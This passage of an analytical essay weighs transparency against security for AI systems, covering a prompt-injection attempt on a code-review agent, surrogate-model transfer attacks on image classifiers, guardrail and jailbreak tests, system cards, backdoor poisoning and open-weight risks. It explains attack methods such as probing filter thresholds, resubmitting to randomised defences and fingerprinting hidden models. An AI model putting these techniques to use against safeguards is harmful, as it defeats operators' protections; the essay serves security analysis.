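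One of the seven targets was a project called ambient-code, whose AI agent reviewed proposed code changes. As with Cline, its public settings let anyone trigger the agent, although Anthropic's documentation called this "a significant security risk". The attacker replaced an instruction file that the agent was supposed to trust. Claude recognised the trick, refused and warned the maintainers. Even if it had obeyed, its tools would have let it read changes and post comments but not alter files. Cline's agent used an older model, Claude Opus 4.5, and the injected text was different, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the narrower permissions. Still, ambient-code shows that an agent can have public settings and accept work from strangers without giving an attacker much to gain.

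### The failures that led to the release

Cline could have prevented the release at several points without hiding anything. An agent that sorts issues only needs to read and reply to them, and if this one had been unable to run commands, it could not have started the attacker's program. Khan also recommended keeping shared files out of any job that holds publishing credentials, and giving test versions credentials that cannot publish regular versions. If Cline had acted on his report in the first three weeks of January, the agent would have been gone before the attack on 28 January. Even after the theft, deleting the right token on 9 February would have prevented the release.

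Another kind of public record helped expose the release. According to Likhith, Cline's legitimate releases came with signed records that linked each package to its source code and build system. Version 2.3.0 had none, and StepSecurity's monitoring flagged it 14 minutes after publication. Cline took nearly eight hours to replace it. Cline then began publishing to npm through a system that issues short-lived credentials for each release, so there is no longer a permanent token that someone could steal or forget about.

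## An experiment on telling attackers whether a model is defended

Cline's attacker had a whole settings file and probably a working example to copy, so we can't tell from the incident how much any single fact helped. In *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning*, Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum (2026) measured the effect of disclosing only whether an image classifier has a defence against attack, not which defence it has. They posted the work in November 2025 and presented a short version at AAMAS, a conference on AI agents, in May 2026. They conclude that concealing whether a model is defended can make it safer. Their results support this, but the benefit is small and depends on exactly what the owner conceals.

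### Altered images and surrogate models

An image classifier gives a picture a label, such as "ostrich". An attacker can often make it give the wrong label by changing many pixels so slightly that people don't notice. An attacker who has a copy of the model can calculate which changes to make. They work out whether brightening or darkening each pixel would increase the model's error, move every pixel a small step in that direction, and repeat. If *x*ₜ is the image after *t* steps, the next image is

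*x*ₜ₊₁ = clip(*x*ₜ + *α* · sign(*g*ₜ))

Here *g*ₜ is the gradient, which measures how the error changes with each pixel, and *α* is the step size. The clip function keeps every pixel within a fixed distance of its original value.

An attacker without a copy of the target model can do the same calculation on a surrogate model and send the finished image to the target. This often works because models trained for the same task tend to make similar mistakes. In the attacks that Fenaux and colleagues tested, the attacker has access only to the surrogate while preparing the image, so choosing a good surrogate is important.

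The usual defence is adversarial training, in which developers alter images during training and teach the model to label them correctly. This changes which parts of a picture the model relies on. *Defense That Attacks* (Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa, 2025) compared two versions of one classifier on a picture of an ostrich. The defended version relied on the head, body and legs, while the ordinary version relied more on the texture of the feathers and patches of background. Disrupting the feather texture may therefore have little effect on a defended model.

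### Nine attacks on 181 models

Fenaux and colleagues collected 92 undefended and 89 defended models and tried nine published attacks on them. They used two standard image collections: CIFAR-10, which has small pictures in ten categories, and ImageNet, which has larger photographs in a thousand. The table shows the percentage of images that the target model labelled wrongly, averaged over the nine attacks. These figures include the errors the models make without any attack, which the first row shows separately.

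| Surrogate | CIFAR-10, undefended target | CIFAR-10, defended target | ImageNet, undefended target | ImageNet, defended target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 6.0 | 12.3 | 24.2 | 28.3 |
| Undefended | 77.4 | 14.8 | 57.4 | 30.0 |
| Defended | 25.3 | 20.4 | 31.3 | 32.3 |

On average, attacks work better when the surrogate and the target are both defended or both undefended. Against defended CIFAR-10 models, attacks made with a defended surrogate raise the error rate by 8.1 percentage points, compared with 2.5 for an undefended one. Against undefended CIFAR-10 models, attacks made with an undefended surrogate raise it by 71.4 points, compared with 19.3 for a defended one.

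The surrogate doesn't need to have the same defence as the target, or even a strong one. The team prepared attacks on ten defended surrogates of varying strength and found that a surrogate's strength did not reliably predict how well the attacks worked. Knowing only whether the target is defended is therefore enough to help an attacker choose a surrogate. However, two of the weakest attacks did slightly better against defended ImageNet models when the surrogate was undefended.

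Djilani, Ghamizi and Cordy (2024) had already found the same pattern on ImageNet in *RobustBlack*. A matching surrogate raised the success rate by an average of 35.19 percentage points against an undefended target and 6.42 points against defended ones.

But Awad and colleagues found that defended surrogates worked better against both defended and undefended targets. Undefended targets mislabelled 73.4% of images when the surrogate was defended and 67.1% when it was not. For defended targets, the figures were 86.8% and 51.9%. An attacker would therefore always use a defended surrogate, so disclosing the target's status would make no difference. The results may differ from those of Djilani and colleagues because Awad and colleagues let each pixel change by up to 16 of its 255 brightness levels, compared with 4 in Djilani and colleagues' main tests, but Awad and colleagues also trained their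 defended models differently.

### The game for one attack

Fenaux and colleagues treated the situation as a game to estimate how much disclosure harms the defender. The defender chooses whether to use a defended or an undefended model, and the attacker chooses which kind of surrogate to use. The attacker's payoff is the target's error rate under attack, including its ordinary errors. The game is zero-sum, so any increase in that rate is an equal loss for the defender.

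The payoffs below are for ImageNet and an attack called VNI-FGSM, a refinement of the step-by-step method described above.

| Surrogate | Undefended target | Defended target |
|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 58.16 | 30.01 |
| Defended | 34.84 | 36.41 |

Suppose the defender uses an undefended model with probability *q*, and the attacker doesn't know which model is in use. The expected error rates are:

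- with an undefended surrogate, 58.16*q* + 30.01(1 − *q*) = 30.01 + 28.15*q*
- with a defended surrogate, 34.84*q* + 36.41(1 − *q*) = 36.41 − 1.57*q*

The attacker will use whichever surrogate gives the higher rate. As *q* increases, the first rate rises and the second falls, so the defender does best when the two rates are equal. This happens when 29.72*q* = 6.40, or *q* = 0.2153, so the defender should use an undefended model 21.53% of the time. The error rate will then be 36.07% whichever surrogate the attacker uses.

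An attacker who knows which model is in use can always match the attack to it. The undefended model then has an error rate of 58.16% and the defended one 36.41%, so the defender should always use the defended one. Telling the attacker which model is in use raises the error rate from 36.07% to 36.41%, or by 34 errors for every 10,000 attacked images.

Telling attackers whether the model was defended hurt the defender in 11 of the 18 combinations of attack and dataset. The largest loss was 1.04 percentage points, and the average over all 18 was 0.24. These games fix the attack in advance, but a real attacker could also choose which attack to use. When the team allowed that choice, the loss was zero on CIFAR-10 and 0.18 points on ImageNet.

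These losses are small because an attacker can guess that the model is defended, and the defender gains little by making that guess wrong. In the VNI-FGSM game, when the attacker has a defended surrogate, a defender who switches to an undefended model lowers the error rate by only 1.57 points.

Secrecy helps more against an attacker who guesses wrong. One who assumes that a defended model is undefended causes an error rate of only 30.01%, and learning the truth would raise it by 6.40 points. Researchers often make this mistake too. Fenaux and colleagues point out that many evaluations use only undefended surrogates, which makes attacks look weaker than they are. On defended CIFAR-10 models, the best attack raised the error rate by 4.61 points with an undefended surrogate and by 17.19 with a defended one. Criminals who copy published methods may make the same mistake, but they can easily correct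 it by trying a defended surrogate.

### How ordinary errors affect the result

A defender might use an undefended model because defended models make more mistakes on ordinary pictures. Without an attack, the error rate on ImageNet is 28.34% for defended models and 24.22% for undefended ones. VNI-FGSM with a defended surrogate adds 10.62 points to the error rate of undefended models and 8.07 to that of defended ones, but the undefended models still have the lower total.

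If the payoffs included only the errors that the attack adds, the defended model would be the better choice against either surrogate. The defender would have no reason to randomise and would lose nothing by revealing the choice. When all 18 games are recalculated this way, revealing the choice loses the defender more than 0.01 points in only three of them, and the largest loss is 0.27 points.

Counting all errors is still reasonable, because an attacker who wants a wrong label doesn't care what caused it. But the game assumes that every picture is an attack, and an owner also cares about unaltered pictures. When attackers know which model is in use, an undefended model makes 21.75 points more errors on attacked pictures and 4.12 points fewer on ordinary ones. If all errors are equally harmful, the undefended model is better unless more than about 16% of the pictures are attacks. For many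 owners, whether to defend the model will therefore matter much more than whether to disclose that choice.

### Announcing the odds and revealing the choice

In the VNI-FGSM game, the owner could announce that it uses an undefended model 21.53% of the time without saying which model is running today. Attackers who knew this would still cause an error rate of 36.07% with either surrogate, so the announcement would not make the owner worse off.

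The same is true of every two-player zero-sum game. Conitzer (2016) explains in *On Stackelberg Mixed Strategies* that openly committing to the best set of probabilities "does not hurt (or help) one bit". This follows from a theorem John von Neumann proved in 1928. For example, a player of rock-paper-scissors can safely announce that they will choose each move a third of the time, but will lose if they announce that their next move is rock.

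Security patrols rely on this difference. *The Mysteries of Security Games* (2016), a paper on calculating the best patrols, considers attackers who watch a site before they strike. They can learn how often guards go to each place, but not where the guards will be on a particular day.

The transparent defender in the experiment does not have this option, because the game lets it commit only to a defended model or an undefended one. The experiment therefore measures how much the defender loses by revealing its choice rather than its policy. If the defender kept randomising and revealed each choice, the average error rate would be 0.2153 × 58.16 + 0.7847 × 36.41 = 41.09%, about five points higher than with secrecy. A defender who has to reveal each choice would therefore do better not to randomise.

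The result is compatible with Kerckhoffs's principle if the random choice is treated as the key. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) accept that a defence may keep a small amount of information secret, provided the owner can easily replace it and attackers cannot extract it by querying the system. A random choice meets the first condition because the owner can choose again.

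It would also let an owner publish the probabilities immediately and a record of its past choices later, so that auditors could check that the owner had followed the policy. The old choices would not help attackers as long as new ones did not depend on them.

### Attackers who can try more than once

The random choice may fail the second test, because attackers can query many systems. Oh et al. (2017) showed in *Towards Reverse-Engineering Black-Box Neural Networks* that outsiders can learn hidden properties of a model from a series of queries and use them to build better attacks.

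An attacker should be able to discover fairly easily whether a model is defended. On CIFAR-10, undefended models mislabel 85.55% of the images that VNI-FGSM prepares on an undefended surrogate, while defended models mislabel 15.68%. Suppose an attacker sends five such images and assumes the model is undefended if the model mislabels at least three. If the model is typical and its errors are independent, the attacker will be right about 97% of the time.

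An owner could prevent this by choosing the model separately for each image, but an attacker could then keep sending the same altered image until it reached an undefended model. With the probabilities from the ImageNet game, the chance of reaching one within ten attempts is 1 − 0.7847^10, or about 91%.

Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) describe the general problem in *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators*. If a randomised classifier labels an image correctly with probability *p*, the chance that it does so *N* times in a row is *p*^*N*, which shrinks with every attempt unless *p* is 0 or 1. A classifier without randomness gives the same answer every time, so an attacker gains nothing by resubmitting an image. The team tested a defence that adds random noise to an image before classifying it. Against attackers who repeated their attempts, this defence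 did worse than a version that used the same noise every time.

An attacker with two attempts may not need to know whether the target is defended, since they can send one image prepared on a defended surrogate and another prepared on an undefended surrogate. As in Swire's model, secrecy is most useful when the attacker gets only one try, so an owner will benefit more from it if they limit repeated attempts.

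Fenaux and colleagues also suggest that owners could combine several defences and conceal which ones they use, though they did not test this. Results from Djilani and colleagues suggest some combinations could backfire. One of the models they attacked was a blend of a defended model and an ordinary one. It did best against a strong attack with full access to the model, but worse than other leading defended models against attackers without that access. Djilani and colleagues think this is because the attackers' surrogates often resemble the ordinary model in the blend.

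### Benefits of disclosure that the game leaves out

The game leaves out any benefits transparency might have. A hospital buying a classifier for medical scans would want to know whether it had a defence, and a supplier that had to answer might be more likely to add one. In the VNI-FGSM game, using a defended model instead of an undefended one lowers the error rate by 21.75 points when attackers know which model they face. If disclosure led just one owner in fifty to make this change, the error rate would fall by an average of 0.44 points per owner, which is more than the 0.34 points added by revealing the choice. The experiment does not show how many owners would make the change.

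The game also assumes that the attacker has already picked a target, so it measures how attackers tailor their attacks but not how they choose targets. Attackers who could compare many companies would have reason to avoid those with defended models and concentrate on the others. Disclosure could then protect companies with defences and expose those without. Staying silent might not help undefended companies for long, because attackers could reasonably suspect that a company with a good defence would advertise it, and that a silent one has none.

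### Tests on language models

The experiment covers only image classifiers, so its figures don't apply directly to language models, where an attacker changes words instead of pixels. Pal, Maddireddy and colleagues (2026) report the closest test on language models in *Persona Guardrail*. They built a guardrail for Uber's customer-facing AI agents. It is a separate model that checks whether each request and reply fits the agent's purpose.

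Pal and colleagues asked six AI models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.5, to get past the guardrail. They varied how much the attackers knew about it. At the lowest level, the attackers knew only the general design. At the next level, they knew exactly which model the guardrail used and how its prompt was structured. At the highest, they had the exact list of requests that the guardrail allowed.

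The list helped attackers most, but the guardrail still blocked over 85% of attacks by the most capable attacker with the list, and at least 90% in the other conditions. Once attackers knew there was a guardrail, learning which model it used gave them no further advantage. These results suggest that a guardrail's detailed rules are more sensitive than the name of its model. But the attacking models refused to write 17% to 71% of the opening attacks, so a criminal with a more compliant model might make better use of the information.

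All these attackers knew that the guardrail existed, so the test does not measure the effect of the disclosure that Fenaux and colleagues studied. Two other studies distinguish or test informed attackers, but neither compares them with uninformed ones. *AlcaTRAz* (2026), which proposes a defence against jailbreaks, describes both kinds of attacker but tests only those who do not know about the defence. *The Model Knows Better* (2026) tests a defence against prompt injection in medical AI systems, using only attackers who know how it works. On 100 medical questions, their attacks succeeded in 3–14% of cases with the defence and 19–52% without it. The defence is clearly useful even when attackers know about it, but the study does not measure how much that knowledge helped them.

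The existence of a chatbot's guardrail would often be hard to hide anyway, because users can usually tell when the chatbot has refused a request. The detailed rules are easier to keep secret. Pal and colleagues published the rules for the four agents in their benchmark so that other researchers could build a similar guardrail, but withheld the exact prompt that Uber uses in production.

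## Model cards, system cards and fully open models

Each time companies release a large model, they must decide what to publish about a whole system, as Uber's researchers did about one guardrail. Some of their system cards run to hundreds of pages. Other developers also publish the model itself, sometimes with its training data and training code. A card describes a possible target, much as an SBOM does, but an attacker can also use a published model as a tool.

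### What readers learn from a system card

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, dated 1 September, covers two versions of one model. Fable, the version for general use, has extra safeguards that stop it from doing certain tasks in biology and cybersecurity. *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, a review on the forum LessWrong, explains that the versions differ in the classifiers, or screening programs, placed on top of Fable. Anyone who gets past the classifiers reaches Mythos's abilities. Attackers can use that fact to decide where to concentrate their effort, but so can researchers who test the safeguards.

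The card describes advances in coding, problem-solving, and mathematical and scientific reasoning. This helps buyers choose a model and helps governments judge what the public can now do with one. Attackers learn little about Fable from the card, because anyone with an account can try the model. They may learn more about Mythos, which few people can use. According to Anthropic's November announcement of the next version, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), organisations must apply for Mythos through programmes for life sciences and cybersecurity. A description of what Mythos can do helps a thief judge how valuable an approved organisation's login would be. But Anthropic could hardly justify restricting Mythos without describing the abilities that led to the restriction.

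Test results are more useful when outsiders produce some of them. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) discusses the November card, which has chapters on biological threats, cybersecurity and prompt injection. The card also includes a report on the model's capabilities by METR, an independent organisation that tests AI models.

Results on resistance to attack always involve a comparison, so they also show attackers which models are weaker. In the June card for Mythos 5, Anthropic reported the best score so far on a prompt-injection benchmark from the security company Gray Swan. In the card for a smaller model, Claude Sonnet 5, it reported better resistance to prompt injection than in the previous version, Sonnet 4.6. That result gives companies still using Sonnet 4.6 a reason to upgrade, but it also gives attackers a reason to look for companies that haven't. Attackers need other information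 to find those companies, such as an AIBOM that names the model version.

In the card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic reports that the model handled harmful requests better in the company's own app, which gives it standing safety instructions, than through the programming interface without such instructions. Businesses that build on the interface learn from this that they should write their own instructions. The result also shows attackers which route has less protection, though they could find that out in an afternoon by trying both.

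Developers also publish results that reflect badly on them. In its card for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI reported that the model's "monitorability", or how readily a monitor can detect misbehaviour, was lower than that of an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. A company that lets Astra act on its systems can respond by giving it fewer permissions. An attacker hoping to hijack the model learns that detection may be harder, but also that OpenAI has added monitoring whenever outside customers let the model use tools. OpenAI's summary of the card mentions this monitoring alongside a more favourable result, that Astra drew about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks.

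### The safeguard users would not have noticed

The most controversial disclosure in the 319-page June card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 was on page 13. Anthropic planned to make Fable less effective for people who appeared to be developing rival large language models. Willison (2026) quotes the company's reasons. It said that recent models can speed up their own development, and that a technical safeguard would avoid helping the people most willing to break its terms, which already forbade using Claude to build competitors. Affected users would get subtly worse answers without being told. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports that the AI researcher Nathan Lambert called the plan "appalling", and that Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, called it "shockingly hostile".

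Silence had some security value here because a rival who gets a slightly worse answer may not know there is a safeguard to get around, whereas one who gets a refusal can reword the request until it succeeds. In Swire's terms, a visible safeguard is like a pit, and a silent one is more like a hidden camera.

Honest users would have been in the same position. A student whose project resembled a rival's might have trusted bad advice, with no way to appeal. Disclosing the plan gave rivals a reason to check Claude's answers against another model's, though a careful rival would probably have done so anyway. It also gave everyone else a chance to object. The objections quickly led Anthropic to change the safeguard and rewrite its description, as recorded in a changelog dated 11 June, two days after the launch (Anthropic, 2026). Requests that trigger the safeguard now go to a different model.

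Anthropic did not publish how the safeguard works. According to the software engineer Addy Osmani, Anthropic explains in the card that attackers could use the details against the model, a reason he considers fair. *Behold Mythos!*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, lists other omissions: the number of parameters (the values a model learns in training), the architecture, the training data and the training methods. An attacker could use some of this information to build a better surrogate, but competitors would want it too, so security may not be the main reason for omitting it.

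### Where *Blueprints of Trust* draws the line

Anthropic chose to disclose the safeguard but not its mechanism, which fits a rule proposed nine months earlier in *Blueprints of Trust* by Sidhpurwala, Fox and colleagues (2025) at Red Hat, a company that sells open-source software. They want developers to publish a system's design, evaluation methods, governance and general hazards for outsiders to review. Developers would use only trusted channels to share exact attack paths, the prompts that testers used to break the system, the thresholds at which filters act and any recipe for getting past them. The team bases its argument on the history of open-source software. In their view, wider scrutiny uncovered more flaws and got them fixed sooner, despite critics' fears that published code would arm attackers.

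The rule is part of the proposed Hazard-Aware System Card. The card would describe the system's architecture and models, list known hazards with the probability of each, explain the guardrails against them, and record every security or safety flaw fixed in the current version. Each safety hazard would get an identifying number, as software flaws get CVE numbers. The card would be machine-readable, so that a buyer's software could reject a system whose card lists a hazard without a remedy.

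Sidhpurwala and colleagues are inconsistent about what to restrict. They put filter thresholds on the restricted list, but their plan for automatically generating cards copies thresholds from the guardrail's settings into the card. They also criticise existing cards for omitting the parts of a system around the model, including its rate limits and patch levels, though a patch level can show an attacker which known flaws are still open.

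Their worked example is about an imaginary health chatbot. Users discover that they can get dangerous medical advice by framing their questions in a particular way. The company strengthens a guardrail, adds an instruction to the chatbot and publishes a new version of the card. The full incident report stays behind an internal link, so a reader could not copy the successful prompts. But the hazard's public title names the kind of framing that worked, so a reader would know what sort of prompt to write.

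Publishing that title is reasonable because the company runs the chatbot itself and fixed it for everyone before updating the card. Attackers can only try variations on a method that the company is now watching for. If customers ran their own copies, attackers could learn from the same title how to approach anyone who had not yet updated. Whether a fact counts as a general hazard or an attack path therefore depends partly on how fast the fix reaches users.

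Thresholds are easier to classify, but an operator cannot always keep them secret. After Fable 5's launch, Osmani found people complaining that its biology filter was far too sensitive. One had asked about Claude's favourite lobe-finned fish and been passed to a weaker model, apparently because the question touched on biology. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) announced in August that an update had cut such transfers by about 85% in the company's tests. The announcement told users what to expect without giving the filter's settings. But users can see when a transfer happens, so an attacker can ask many similar questions and work out roughly where the threshold lies. Keeping the exact threshold secret makes the attacker do this extra work, and the operator can limit the probing by watching for it.

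### When the sensitive fact is a missing safeguard

The line in *Blueprints of Trust* mainly guards against attack tailoring, because the restricted details are the ones an attacker needs after choosing a system. It does much less to prevent target selection. *Position* (Kale, Portnoff and colleagues, 2026), a paper for a machine learning conference in July, shows why this matters for child safety. The team is from Carnegie Mellon University and Thorn, a non-profit that works to prevent child sexual abuse.

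A model card could record what the developer has done to stop a model from producing child sexual abuse material. Writing this down would make developers check their safeguards and help responsible companies choose a well-protected model. But offenders could read the same cards to find models without protection. Under the rule in *Blueprints of Trust*, the developer would publish that a safeguard is missing, because this is a general fact about the model's hazards and doesn't describe an attack path.

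Cards currently include little about child safety. Kale and colleagues looked for public documentation on 14 widely used image and video generators. Nine had a card, and only two of those, both for versions of OpenAI's Sora, had sections on child safety. The team warns that a developer may have safeguards it has not documented. Offenders and companies trying to choose a safe model can therefore infer little from a missing section. If a law required every developer to state what child safety safeguards it has, both groups could rely on the answer "none".

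Nobody has measured how much offenders would gain. Kale and colleagues describe offenders as already working together to defeat safeguards, and those who share what they know may have little use for model cards. A public list would be more helpful to a newcomer without such contacts, as Shevlane and Dafoe would predict.

Restricting the audience would help less than it does for SBOMs. Suppose developers sent the details only to a regulator, which then published a list of models that had passed. Offenders could infer that a model missing from the list had failed or had never been tested, and they could use that information unless they had no way to get the missing models. Kale and colleagues similarly observe that disclosing safeguards works only if release depends on having them, whereas a developer can now release a model with none. If hosting sites and regulators refused unprotected models,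 every available card would show that the model had safeguards, and offenders could not use the cards to choose.

### Why a language model is harder to repair than software

Developers who publish a whole model can withhold very little. In their review *Can Open Be Too Open?* (2026), Zingg, Tramèr and two fellow computer scientists at ETH Zurich call a model fully transparent if its developer releases its weights (the learned numbers that determine its answers), all or most of its training data, and its pipeline (the code and documentation for filtering the data and training the model). Switzerland's Apertus 1.5 and the OLMo models from the American institute Ai2 qualify. Most other downloadable models, such as Meta's Llama 4, come with open weights only.

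Supporters of full transparency often argue that it makes models more secure, as open code does for software. Zingg and colleagues reply that language models differ from software in four ways that weaken the comparison.

Users can't confirm that a model's published weights came from its published data, because they can't reproduce the model. Anyone can rebuild many open-source programs from the published code and check that the result matches the official version bit for bit. But retraining a large model costs far too much for almost everyone, and because training involves randomness, the same code and data would produce different weights anyway. Researchers have proposed cryptographic and other proofs of training, but these are fragile, too expensive or so far practical only for small models.

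Models are harder for developers to patch than programs. Training a model a little more or making it "unlearn" something costs less than retraining it from scratch, but both methods are unreliable and sometimes only hide the weakness. Retraining from scratch is more dependable, but even that cannot guarantee safe answers, because a model produces text that was never in its training data. Developers also have no established way to send updates to people who have downloaded a model, and an update may not work on copies those people have modified.

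A weakness in a model can harm people who don't run it. A company that uses a flawed program is usually the one at risk, so it wants the patch, and each company that installs it leaves attackers one fewer target. But when someone misuses a model to plan an attack on others, the attacker is the one running the model and will keep the vulnerable version. The developer cannot recall the weights once they are public, and upgrades by honest users don't protect the attacker's victims.

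The models are also hard to interpret. People write code for other people to read, but nobody can tell from a model's weights how it will behave, and the training data is too large to inspect closely. Reviewers are therefore less likely to find a weakness before an attacker uses it. Zingg and colleagues add that the difficulty may hinder attackers too, because someone who plants bad data in a training set cannot be sure what effect the data will have.

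The argument about harm to others applies to misuse but not to prompt injection. When a company's AI agent follows instructions that a stranger has planted, the company itself is the victim, so it has a strong reason to switch to a more resistant model. Owners still want to repair their systems against most of the attacks that AIBOMs, settings files and commit labels could assist, although this is harder than repairing ordinary software.

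Fable 5 shows how a company can defend a model whose weights it keeps private. A jailbreak technique led the US government to impose temporary export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*, reported on 1 July that Anthropic had added a classifier that blocks the technique in over 99% of cases. The classifier only had to stop the technique from reaching its goal, not repair the model. It protected every copy of Fable at once because they all run behind Anthropic's filters.

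The remaining failures could still matter. If one attempt in a hundred succeeded at random, someone who made 100 attempts would have a 63% chance (1 − 0.99^100) of succeeding at least once. But Anthropic can monitor the service that each attempt would pass through, and can suspend an account that keeps trying. The developer of a published model can release a similar classifier, but the people most likely to misuse the model will not install it.

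This also limits how much Kerckhoffs's principle helps with fully open models. A hosted model's filters are not strictly a key, but the owner can change them after a leak, whereas the developer of a fully open model has no secret component to change.

### Open data, open weights and an open pipeline

Zingg and colleagues assess each part of a model separately, because a developer can publish one and withhold another.

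| What the developer publishes | How it can help attackers | How it can help defenders and the public |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Shows where safety training is thinnest. If the data is a list of web addresses, outsiders may be able to change what is there | Lets people check whether the developer trained the model on the questions used to test it |
| Weights | Makes attacks more effective and the removal of safeguards cheap. Some attacks also work on other models | Lets people test the exact model they will use, study its workings and keep it if the developer withdraws it |
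| Training pipeline | Helps attackers get planted data past the filters, and may help them get past guardrails | Lets people find malicious code, check how the developer selected the data and audit its safety measures |

The evidence that disclosure helps attackers is strongest for model weights. Attacks designed with full access to a model can outperform the best ones designed without it, and researchers have repeatedly removed a model's safety training at low cost. Some attacks developed on open models also succeed against closed ones, so publishing one model's weights can make other companies' products less safe. Open weights make less difference to privacy. Tests of whether a particular record was in the training data work only slightly better with the weights than without them.

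The case against publishing training data relies more on inference. Models are easier to misuse in languages that their safety training covers poorly, and the data would show an attacker which languages those are. But an attacker can also find out by trying several languages, and Zingg and colleagues cite no experiment that compares the two methods. Publishing data carries a clearer risk for developers, since copyright holders can search it for their work and sue, and some developers now publish less for this reason. Withholding the data does not fully protect the people in it, because researchers have extracted training data from closed models by prompting them.

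Zingg and colleagues conclude that open data and weights give no meaningful help in exposing poisoned material. A few poisoned documents can be enough to plant a backdoor, and whoever writes them can disguise them. Even if somebody found such a document, it would be hard to show whether the developer had planted it or collected it by accident.

The arguments for and against publishing the pipeline are more evenly balanced. Most of it is ordinary code, so the usual benefits of open source apply. For example, reviewers have found malicious scripts packaged with models on public sites. But the pipeline also includes the filter that removes dangerous material before training. This filter is one of the few safeguards that still work after the weights are public, because attackers cannot easily extract information that a model never learned. An attacker who knows how the filter works can write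 poisoned text that passes it. A developer who publishes weights therefore has good reason to keep the filter's exact rules private, as *Blueprints of Trust* recommends for filters in general.

Zingg and colleagues suggest different levels of openness for different cases. For users who want to run and adapt a model themselves, open weights with closed data and a closed pipeline may be best. For users with little technical skill, who would not benefit from the weights, they suggest a closed model. Where a country requires an audit before release, the developer could disclose everything, but only to the auditor.

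The first of these suggestions may undervalue open data. A user who runs a model still wants to know whether its test scores are genuine, and Zingg and colleagues themselves point out that outsiders can check this only by searching the training data for the test questions. But a list of sources like the one in an AIBOM is enough for tracing contaminated datasets, and the developer could publish that list without the data.

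### What outsiders can check

The main argument for openness is that defenders have learned a great deal from it. Zingg and colleagues acknowledge that research on open-weight models produced much of what is known about language models' weaknesses, and that developers have applied the results to closed models. Users can also scan an open-weight model for weaknesses before they rely on it. Without open-weight models, the developers' staff and the outsiders they admitted would do most of this work.

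Zingg and colleagues still think attackers benefit more, because finding a weakness now depends mainly on how much computing somebody will pay for, and attackers profit directly from what they find. Once a weakness is found, the developer has no cheap and reliable way to repair it. They base this view on judgement rather than measurement. They note that attacks without access to the weights already succeed in many cases, so publishing the weights could add a lot of danger for a well-defended closed model and little for a poorly defended one. They ask future researchers to quantify the added danger for each component.

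Users of a closed model have to believe the developer. They can question the model and repeat published tests on it, but they can't be sure that the developer will serve the same model tomorrow. Someone who has downloaded an open model's weights at least knows which model is running.

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, argue that system cards cannot solve this problem. Public documents rarely give the exact conditions of a test, and readers cannot tell whether the developer softened or left out bad results. Many of the missing details are legitimately confidential, and laypeople could not interpret them. They propose giving independent auditors secure access to models, training records and staff, much as financial auditors get access to a company's books. Boards, executives and sometimes regulators would receive the full report, and the public would receive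 a summary or redacted version.

This is tiered disclosure with a check on whether the public part is true. Brundage and colleagues define four levels of assurance, from the best current practice up to audits that could rule out significant deception by the company, though the top two are not yet feasible. Several contributors work for organisations that assess AI models and would benefit from more demand for audits, but this doesn't weaken the observation that readers can't verify a system card by reading it.

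Auditors would also face the reproducibility problem. Zingg and colleagues warn that an auditor may inspect a developer's data and code without being able to prove that this data and code produced the model on sale. Attested training might solve this. The developer trains the model inside protected hardware, which signs a record linking the code, the data and the finished weights, so that any later change to them would show. Users would then have to trust the hardware's manufacturer instead of the developer. So far, researchers have achieved attested training only for small models and for fine-tuning.

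If attested training worked for the largest models, it would considerably strengthen the case for full openness, because members of the public can check the signed record only if they have the data, code and weights to compare with it. Zingg and colleagues name attested training at that scale as one of two developments that could change their conclusion. The other is a tool that reliably finds backdoors in training data, which would give defenders a use for open data that they currently lack.

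### Whether a company can hide which model it uses

An attacker who knows which model a company uses can use the results in that model's system card against the company. Some companies therefore prefer not to name the model behind their product. The name is hard to keep secret, because models differ in how they phrase and lay out their answers, which requests they refuse and what mistakes they make.

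Zingg and colleagues list "behavioral fingerprinting" among the few checks available to users of closed models. A customer who suspects that a provider has quietly switched to a cheaper model can compare the answers they receive with those of the advertised model. An attacker can use the same comparison to identify a model that the provider has not named. The attacker can usually get samples for comparison, since anyone with an account or the necessary hardware can use most of the candidate models.

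An attacker can identify a model by combining several unreliable clues. Suppose the attacker has narrowed the choice to two models and has a set of questions that one model answers in a characteristic way 70% of the time and the other 30%. If the answers are independent, an attacker who asks 15 of these questions and goes with the majority will be right about 95% of the time. More candidates or smaller differences would require more questions, but a public chatbot may answer hundreds without anyone noticing.

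Real products complicate the test. The company's instructions and further training on its data can change a model's style, and neighbouring versions of one model may be hard to tell apart. Some products also use several models. Before the August update, for example, biology questions put to Fable 5 were sometimes answered by another model. These obstacles make an exact version harder to identify than a model family, and an attacker needs the exact version to exploit a difference like the one between Sonnet 4.6 and Sonnet 5.

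Knowing the model's name may not help an attacker much. It gave attackers no further advantage in the test of Uber's guardrail, and they could predict many flaws in AI-written websites without it. The name is more useful for choosing a surrogate model, though it helps less when attacks carry over between models.

Withholding a model's name harms honest users more than attackers. A hospital that does not know which model its supplier uses cannot look up the system card to learn whether the developer has found a weakness or released a more resistant version. The hospital could try to identify the model with a fingerprinting test, but few hospitals would think of it, while an attacker who needs the name has a reason to run one. A supplier worried about publishing the model's exact version can still disclose it to customers under contract.

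## Telling people that an AI judges their case

A hospital can require its supplier by contract to name the model behind a product. People rarely have such power over an organisation that uses AI to help judge their benefit claim, job application or research paper. They have a strong claim to know that AI is involved, because they are the ones harmed by a mistake. BEUC (2026), a European consumer group, argues in *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* that people who can't see why an algorithm decided against them can't challenge an unfair or mistaken decision. But the same people may gain from fooling the system.

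### A notice, the factors and the model

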